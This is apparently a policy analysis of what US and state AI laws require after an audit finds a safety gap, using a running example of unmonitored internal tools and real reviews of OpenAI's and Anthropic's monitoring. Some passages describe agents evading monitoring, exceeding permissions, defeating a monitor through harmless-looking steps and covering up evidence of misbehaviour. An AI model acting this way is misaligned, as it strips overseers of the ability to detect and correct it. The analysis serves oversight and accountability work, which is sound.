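OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He told the Associated Press that the steps include publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

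The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, so the full scope of the problem is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state had already served an investigative subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to the International Business Times UK. By 17 November no court had ruled on either side's claims.

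#### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because breaches of other statutes can count as "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state had good reasons to build the case on the older laws, though we can only infer which of those reasons mattered to Bonta.

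The remedy is probably the main reason to sue OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than rely on SB 53. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which would not by itself make OpenAI change how it tests models. Under unfair-competition and nuisance law, a judge can order the company to change its practices. The order could require specific monitoring by a set date, with reports to the court, and OpenAI would be in contempt if it disobeyed. This would give OpenAI a binding duty to repair, which California's AI statutes don't create.

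The older laws are also broader than SB 53, which punishes a list of failures much like the one in Illinois. The state would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a prohibited statement. Careless testing isn't on the list unless the framework ruled it out. The duty to report critical safety incidents may not help much either, because most kinds of incident in the shared template involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack meets that test. SB 53 also excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, whereas a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can depend on whether the public was likely to be misled.

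This breadth comes with uncertainty. No auditor had reported under state law on OpenAI's monitoring, so Bonta has to assemble the evidence himself and prove his case against a well-funded defendant. He also has to persuade a judge that internal testing can be a public nuisance, on facts unlike those of most nuisance cases. If OpenAI completes its repairs before trial, it could argue that no order is needed. The suit might still have prompted those repairs, but no judge would have defined what counts as complete.

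Illinois has kept the same option open, because its Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. An Illinois Attorney General with a damning audit report from 2028 would have better evidence than Bonta has, but would still have to rely on older law to get an order requiring repairs.

### The laws compared

| Law | Duty to be audited | Duty to repair | Deadline | Power to halt | Maximum penalty |
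|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No; state can sue over the underlying breach | 30 days to publish the report; none for repair | None for a safety gap | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| California SB 53 | No | No; state can sue over the underlying breach | None for repair | None | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | None for developers; auditors may cure faults before removal from the register | "Reasonable" time for auditors | Only over auditors | Loss of designation or registration |
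| New York RAISE Act | No | No; state can sue over the underlying breach | None for repair | None for a safety gap | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can evaluate the model | Yes, once the Commission requests measures or makes commitments binding | Case by case | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
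| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | None enforceable | None enforceable | None | None |
| California unfair-competition and nuisance law | No | Only if a court orders it | Set by the court | Court can prohibit specific practices | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus repayment of money and profits |

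## What would proposed US federal bills require after a bad report?

Congress has not passed a law on AI audits, but several members want one. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would give the largest developers 14 days to describe how they will fix the problems an outside assessor finds, and 30 days to report to the government, but it would set no deadline for finishing the repairs.

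The bill is likely to change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. She had not published it by the end of the month, so the July text is still the only complete version.

### The audit and the assessment

The bill sets out two outside reviews, for two sizes of company. Section 4 applies to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Section 5 adds duties for a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

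Section 4 requires a yearly audit of whether the developer followed its own framework. The report's contents and the 30-day limit for publishing it are nearly the same as in Illinois, and here too the developer doesn't have to answer the auditor.

The penalties are much stronger than in Illinois, though. Section 4 requires a developer to comply with its framework, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The US Attorney General can also seek an injunction to make the developer comply, and so can state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports under the bill. If the developer in the running example promised to monitor all internal use and left some tools unmonitored, a court could order it to monitor them.

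Section 5 requires an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer has promised. An independent verification organization (IVO) does the assessment, as in California's SB 813, but it would need a federal licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO looks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a loose standard that depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. The assessment explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally.

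The difference matters if a developer has promised little. If its framework covers monitoring customers' use but not its own staff's, the section 4 auditor would have no deviation to report, but an IVO could still report the unmonitored internal use as a deficiency.

### The section 5 calendar for a monitoring gap

Suppose an IVO finds that staff can launch internal tools without telling the monitoring team, and that four such tools are running unmonitored. It recommends connecting the four tools to the monitor and denying model access to any new tool until it is connected. The IVO submits its report on 1 March 2030, and every party takes all the time the bill allows.

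| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 March | 14 | The developer sends the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO sends the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the IVO's report |
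| 1 September | 184 | Latest date for the IVO's next regular report |
| 15 September to 1 October | 198 to 214 | The developer and the IVO go through the same response steps again |

Sending the report to the developer and the government on 1 March is a good rule, because the developer can't withhold or edit bad findings before the government reads them. The developer and the IVO could still negotiate over a draft before the IVO submits it.

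The developer's response on 15 March must describe actions that implement the IVO's recommendations. Unlike a platform under the Digital Services Act, the developer has no express right to refuse a recommendation and give its reasons. It also gets no separate period to dispute the facts, whereas a nuclear plant's owner gets 40 days. If the four tools do run through a second monitor that the IVO overlooked, the developer would have to explain this in the same 14-day response. But the developer only has to describe what it "intends" to do, so it could meet the deadline by writing that it will connect the tools by December.

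The IVO might well conclude on 22 March that December is too late. If it does, the developer only has to pass the negative opinion on to the Under Secretary by 31 March and doesn't have to submit a better plan.

The post-assessment report must contain the framework, the IVO's contact details, and a summary of the key findings that includes the IVO's opinion. Surprisingly, it doesn't have to include the developer's own description of its repairs, so the Under Secretary could learn that the IVO thinks a plan is adequate without seeing the plan. The Under Secretary can add required items by regulation, and the developer's description should probably be the first. The public would learn even less, because the developer has to publish the IVO's report but not the IVO's opinion on the repair.

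The bill schedules no further step on the repair from 1 April to 31 August. The developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. But that summary doesn't have to cover progress on the IVO's recommendations. The IVO's assessment is ongoing, and the IVO can choose to report more often, but it only has to report every six months.

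#### Checks between regular reports

The Under Secretary can order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check whether a developer has carried out corrective actions. In the example, the Under Secretary could send the IVO back on 1 June to test whether the four tools reach the monitor. This is the bill's closest equivalent to follow-up monitoring, but it is optional and has no fixed timetable. It's also unclear whether a bad result would start a new 14-day response period, because the duty to respond refers only to the IVO's regular reports.

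An IVO must also submit a supplemental report within seven days of determining, in light of new information or changes to a model, that one of these is true:

- an earlier finding that the developer's mitigation was acceptable is no longer valid
- the corrective actions it recommended earlier would no longer be adequate
- something the developer stated in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading

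For example, the developer might give staff a far more capable model in May. On 10 May the IVO determines that connecting the tools to the old monitor would no longer be enough, and reports this on 17 May. The developer must describe its new plan to the IVO by 24 May (day 7), and the IVO must give its opinion by 31 May (day 14). By 7 June (day 21), the developer must send the Under Secretary both that opinion and a response identifying its actions. The government therefore does receive the plan under this faster procedure.

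A missed repair is not in itself a reason for a supplemental report. If the developer had said in its post-assessment report that it would connect the tools by 1 May, the IVO could treat that statement as no longer accurate once the date was missed. But the developer doesn't have to include its plan in that report, so a cautious legal department would probably leave the date out.

### Does the developer have to finish the repair?

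Section 5(p) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, again with each day counting separately. A very large developer can owe them if it:

- fails to hire an IVO or give it access
- misses a required response or report
- refuses an ad hoc assessment
- fails to publish the IVO's report
- makes a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report

The list does not include failure to carry out a recommended repair. A developer can owe a penalty for filing its description one day late, but owes none under section 5 if it files on time and then repairs nothing. An IVO may refer any violation of section 5 to the Attorney General, but failure to repair would not be a violation.

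The Attorney General can seek an injunction to enforce section 5's provisions, and could argue that they include a duty to repair. Section 5(b) mentions "corrective action obligations under this section", and a court might infer such a duty from that phrase. I don't expect this to work reliably, because the other subsections only oblige the developer to describe and report its actions. A developer that never meant to do what it promised might have made a misrepresentation, but its intentions would be hard to prove.

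Regulations could fix part of the problem. An applicant for an IVO licence must submit its procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action", so the Under Secretary could insist on procedures that set a date for every recommendation, and could require those dates in the post-assessment report. Missed dates would then be on record and could lead to supplemental reports, but not to a penalty. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase is in a list of rules about IVOs, so it most likely concerns corrective action by an IVO.

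Section 4 works better when the gap also violates the developer's framework. The developer in the example promised to monitor internal use, so it would face daily penalties until it connected the tools. However, as in Illinois, it could amend its framework to cover only the tools it already monitors, and publish a justification within 30 days. Penalties would then stop accruing. The IVO would presumably call the narrower framework inadequate in its next report, and the developer would have 14 days to describe how it intends to respond.

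A developer could thus weaken its framework and turn an enforceable breach into a criticism that it only has to answer. The Under Secretary could make this harder by including monitoring of internal use in the minimum framework requirements that the bill calls for within 180 days of enactment. Congress could solve the problem more directly by adding to the penalty list any failure to complete a corrective action by the date in the developer's plan.

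### Emergency orders

Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose such a risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that only the risk has to be present, even if the catastrophe might be years away. A developer would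 reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

The Secretary must issue a provisional order before a final one. The developer must first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can issue the order first and give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, with the burden of proof on the government. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

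Every order must include a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must also describe that repair. This is the only step in the sequence where the government must set a timeline for an individual developer, and the timeline applies to obeying the restrictions, not to making the repair. The developer could leave the model switched off and never repair it, which would be safe enough. To use the model again, the developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

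An order can also depend on whether a particular safeguard is present. In the example, the Secretary could forbid staff to use the model through any unmonitored tool until the developer connects that tool to the monitor. This fits the gap much better than withdrawing the model from the market, which the EU can do. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by retraining.

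Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to 10 years. But most monitoring gaps wouldn't justify an emergency order. Four unwatched tools might be a serious weakness without presenting an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary has no milder order for that kind of weakness.

### When an IVO loses its licence

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if they find, for example, that the IVO's plan was misleading, that the IVO is no longer independent, or that technology has made its methods obsolete.

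The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable mitigation. To keep its licence, the IVO must demonstrate that it identified the failure in a regular or supplemental report and recommended adequate corrective actions. It must also demonstrate that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out those actions, with no fault in the IVO's own work.

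Suppose an agent running through one of the four unwatched tools breaks into another company's systems in August. The IVO has a good defence because it reported the gap on 1 March, but it would have none if it had only mentioned the gap in a phone call. If its 22 March opinion had approved a plan that left the tools unconnected until December, the Under Secretary could reasonably blame the IVO for the delay.

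This gives an IVO a strong reason to put every defect in writing and to be strict about the developer's plans, which helps offset the conflict of interest created by the developer hiring the IVO. Section 4 prohibits paying an auditor according to the results, but section 5 has no such rule for IVOs and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Unlike the accreditation rules for US colleges, the bill also does nothing to deter a developer from replacing an IVO after a bad report.

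The same rule could lead to defensive reporting. An IVO that fears for its licence might list every small weakness and recommend the most expensive repair for each, which could make the serious problems harder to spot. The NRC grades findings by severity, but the bill has no system for doing so. The IVO also has little to gain from following up on the repair, because once it has reported the gap and recommended an adequate solution, its licence is fairly safe whether or not the developer acts.

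An IVO can lose little besides its licence. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. If only two or three IVOs existed, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one's licence, since its clients would need another assessor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem.

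### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their models. Evaluators that found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. In the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists. If an evaluator noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, Anthropic's version could allow it to wait seven weeks longer to report it.

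Both bills set almost the same harm threshold, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft lists fewer causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The bills differ more on who can stop a model. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first, with courts reviewing the final order later.

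Going to a judge first would protect developers from a politically motivated order. This is a concern for Anthropic, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But going to a judge would take longer in an emergency, when days might matter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Its article doesn't mention a repair plan. If the draft has none, an evaluator who found the monitoring gap couldn't trigger any action under it unless the risk was imminent.

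Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-part framework on 7 October. It is not yet a bill. MeriTalk reports that under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that a developer meets them before it releases a covered model.

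An audit before release could get repairs done without a repair deadline, because a developer that wants to sell its model would hurry to pass. Auditors would also have a federal standard to apply, whereas the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves the methods to each IVO. But a pre-release audit would work less well for the monitoring gap, because staff may use a model internally for months before its release, when the developer would have no commercial deadline. Cantwell also wants continuous testing, which might find the gap earlier, but the outline as reported doesn't specify what a developer would have to do about a bad result.

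### Arguments for and against the FRONTIER Act

The best argument for the bill is that licensed assessors can adapt faster than a statute can. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. A rule about monitoring that Congress wrote in 2026 might well be useless by 2028, and under the bill an assessor can lose its licence for using obsolete methods. The drawback is that developers and courts have less guidance when they disagree about whether a repair is good enough.

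Fathom, which supports independent verification, favours a competitive market of verifiers. I'm less convinced. Competition could produce better methods, but IVOs would compete for business from the companies they assess, which might prefer lenient verifiers. The threat of losing their licence would discourage leniency, but it's hard to know in advance which pressure would be stronger.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

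Critics object mainly to the bill's effect on state law. The July text would stop states from giving AI developers new duties to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement. It would not affect generally applicable laws, so California could most likely still bring a suit like the one against OpenAI.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that three years of preemption would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from an earlier draft. The July text has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules are expensive, particularly for smaller businesses.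 His argument is weaker for this bill than for AI regulation in general, because only companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI would have to undergo the bill's audits.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from an advocacy group, adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But an unrepaired gap isn't an incident, and the bill doesn't protect against retaliation. This is a serious weakness for remediation, because up to six months can pass between an IVO's regular reports, and in that time the employees may be the only people who know that nobody has connected the tools.

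### Prospects in the new Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 expires, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump has so far preferred voluntary pledges. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell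 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

Trahan's rewrite adapts the bill to the new majority. It would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This answers the states' main objection, but the bill could lose support among Republicans and companies that wanted a single national rule.

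The bill also has competitors. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also hopes to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would do little about unmonitored internal tools. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and enters the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. His proposal would come closer to a duty to repair, but he has published only an agenda so far.

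Even if Congress acted quickly, the first section 5 report would be years away. If Congress passed the July text on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO then got its licence in April 2028, very large developers would have another year to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until October 2029. The federal compliance audits would start sooner, by July 2028. But the July text would probably cancel the Illinois audits as soon as it became law, six months before they could begin.

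## Who checks that a gap has been fixed?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would give its opinion on a developer's planned repairs, but the bill sets no date for testing the finished repairs. Voluntary reviews have had the same weakness so far. In 2026 two outside researchers found holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched the holes affecting its production safeguards, and the researchers published their summary without checking the patches. Evidence from privacy regulation and pollution control suggests that checks are much more useful when the company being checked doesn't control them.

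### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence that a developer has closed a gap can be the developer's own statement, documents, a retest by the auditor who found the gap, or a test by someone new. In the running example, the developer has to show that the monitor now covers the four internal tools that were unwatched.

**The developer's statement** is the quickest and cheapest evidence, and it may be enough for a minor gap. But the person making it may be wrong, for instance if they don't know that a team launched a fifth tool last week. The wording can also cover less than it seems to. A developer that says it has connected "all production tools" may have left out the experimental ones. The statement is still worth having in writing, dated and signed by a senior person, because a false one can expose the company to a legal claim.

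Change records, settings and logs can show that somebody did the work. They are weaker evidence that the work had the intended effect. For example, they might show that a tool sends all its traffic to a monitor, even if the monitor detects nothing. The developer also usually picks which documents to hand over, and its AI agents may have altered some of them. In an October 2026 article listed in its *Updates*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

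Anyone checking a fix through documents also needs something to compare them with. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI published which outside recommendations it had applied and why. METR wanted to mention how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, to help explain how OpenAI had followed up on one recommendation. OpenAI had METR remove this because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost the comparison between the draft and the published paper.

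**A retest by the original auditor** can be quick because the auditor knows how to reproduce the fault. But the developer knows what the auditor will try and may have fixed only that. The auditor might launch the four tools, see the monitor flag a planted violation in each, and never learn about the fifth. An auditor who recommended the repair also has some reason to want it to have worked.

A new tester doesn't share the first auditor's assumptions and is more likely to find related faults. But they need time to learn the system, and they could miss the original fault if the first report is confidential. It would be sensible to let them search on their own first, then give them the full report so they can repeat the old tests.

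Even if a tester plants 60 violations and the monitor catches all of them, the monitor could still be missing about 5 percent of such violations (the 95 percent confidence limit is usually approximated as three divided by the number of trials). If the tester plants only 10 and the monitor catches them all, the limit is about 26 percent. These limits apply only to violations like the ones the tester thought to plant.

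### Repairs that a newer model defeats

A repair can also pass an honest, accurate test and later become inadequate when the developer changes the model. Suppose the monitor is an AI model that reads records of what agents do. In March it catches 57 of 60 planted violations by the agents then in use. In May the developer gives staff a more capable model, which can break the same rule through a series of steps that each look harmless. The monitor now catches 35 of 60, even though the repair is still in place.

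The Alignment Forum essay *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that without a debate about what counts as an adequate safeguard, companies will adopt measures that work for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model.

A closure decision should therefore name the models and monitor that the tester used, and it should lapse when the developer replaces either with something materially different. The tester can then recheck the fix without repeating the whole audit. Running the old test cases against the new model takes a day or two, and the tester can then add some new ones, since a more capable model may find routes that the old cases don't cover. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 produced records of simulated attacks and a small test set, the kind of material a later tester could reuse.

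### The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring

The closest real case to the running example is a review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises.

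The researchers found several new weaknesses, including ways agents could have avoided monitoring or exceeded their permissions. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

If OpenAI later reported coverage of 93 percent, a checker would need a better baseline than that range to tell whether coverage had risen sharply from 75 percent or fallen slightly from 94. "Eligible for monitoring" is also a lower bar than "monitored", and lower still than "caught when something goes wrong".

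OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended, METR and Redwood published a broad summary. They had agreed to publish no more than that and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Reviewers in some earlier evaluations could independently disclose what a company had redacted, but METR and Redwood could not. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

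By the time of publication, OpenAI had told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. They said they had not verified this. The public evidence that the gap is closed is therefore OpenAI's own statement, which doesn't cover weaknesses outside production safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how many of those there were, because the full list is in the private report.

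None of this suggests that the statement is false. OpenAI had a strong reason to make the repairs, and it was already expanding the monitoring system while the researchers were there. The researchers assessed the system as it stood up to and including 21 July, so some findings may have been out of date by August for good reasons. The exercise was also a pilot of deep access and had no closure stage. But two people who already knew the system could probably have retested the main weaknesses in much less than three weeks, and there were ten weeks before publication in which to do it.

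METR and Redwood staff also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remediation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog. Two outside teams therefore examined OpenAI in one summer, and neither checked its fixes.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

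On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will study its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the programme to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Possible use for checking repairs |
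|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Could expose a failed repair to the detection systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers make repairs |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, probably, the monitoring system again | The second monitoring assessment could retest the summer's findings |
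| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment after training | Could show that a test used to close a gap is too weak |

METR's second monitoring assessment is the closest thing to a retest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing it as only "preliminarily agreed". If METR goes back, it could check the summer's patches and look for new weaknesses on the same visit. But the terms reported so far don't require OpenAI to let an assessor retest a fix, and they don't assign any assessor to report which findings remain open.

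The publication terms are clearest for Apollo, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

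Apollo's terms are better than some earlier terms because an unrepaired weakness could appear in a public report even if OpenAI preferred otherwise. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

The rule on conversations with staff could still keep Apollo from reporting that a fix is incomplete. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a patch covers only half the affected tools. To publish this, Apollo would have to identify the unpatched tools itself or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, which would at least warn readers.

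In September OpenAI published principles that would give developers time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods. Delaying publication is reasonable because publishing a live weakness can help attackers. But the delay pressures the developer to make repairs only if the assessor can publish something when it ends, even if the repairs are unfinished. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often set a deadline like this, commonly 90 days.

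Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* comes close to this approach. Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm, and aims to keep its freedom to publish so that developers have a reason to fix them. It is less clear how far that freedom extends to what Transluce learns inside OpenAI under a separate agreement.

#### Criticism of the access terms

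Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

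Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. For checking a repair, the choice of staff is probably the worse restriction, because the people who can best explain why a patch is incomplete are often the engineers who had to work with it, and OpenAI may not choose them.

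OpenAI has some reason to be careful. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and assessors can also be targets of attacks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they got no sensitive information. These risks justify supervised devices and background checks, but they are a weaker reason for letting the company choose whom an assessor may question about a repair.

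### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's record is similar. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report for the model concerned. METR wrote in March that "some" had since been patched. This is more candid than a general assurance, since readers can see that other weaknesses were still open, but they can't tell how many or whether Anthropic has fixed them since.

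Anthropic has outside reviewers return regularly. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and again in the August report. A reviewer who returns every six months can notice whether the company acted on earlier criticism, but this is still mostly a check on documents. The employee-level access that Anthropic has promised would make real retests much easier, though it wouldn't require anyone to run them.

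Google has tried a method that could be very useful for retests. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini with questions that Google never saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how both sides approved the code in advance, before encrypted questions and model weights went into a protected area of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. A developer can't tailor a repair to questions it has never seen, so AVERI could in principle reuse them on the next model.

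The result went to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score was published. If AVERI found a gap, the public doesn't know about it and can't ask whether Google fixed it.

Google also took part in a pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it monitored AI use. Repeating the pilot with the same questions would show whether monitoring had improved, though it would be a slow way to check any single fix.

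### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Yet in December 2015, The Guardian had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data that an outside app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

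Facebook's own response to the leak relied on self-certification, the weakest kind of evidence that a gap has been fixed. It removed the app and had its developer and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data. In March 2018, Facebook announced it had received reports that they had not deleted all of it.

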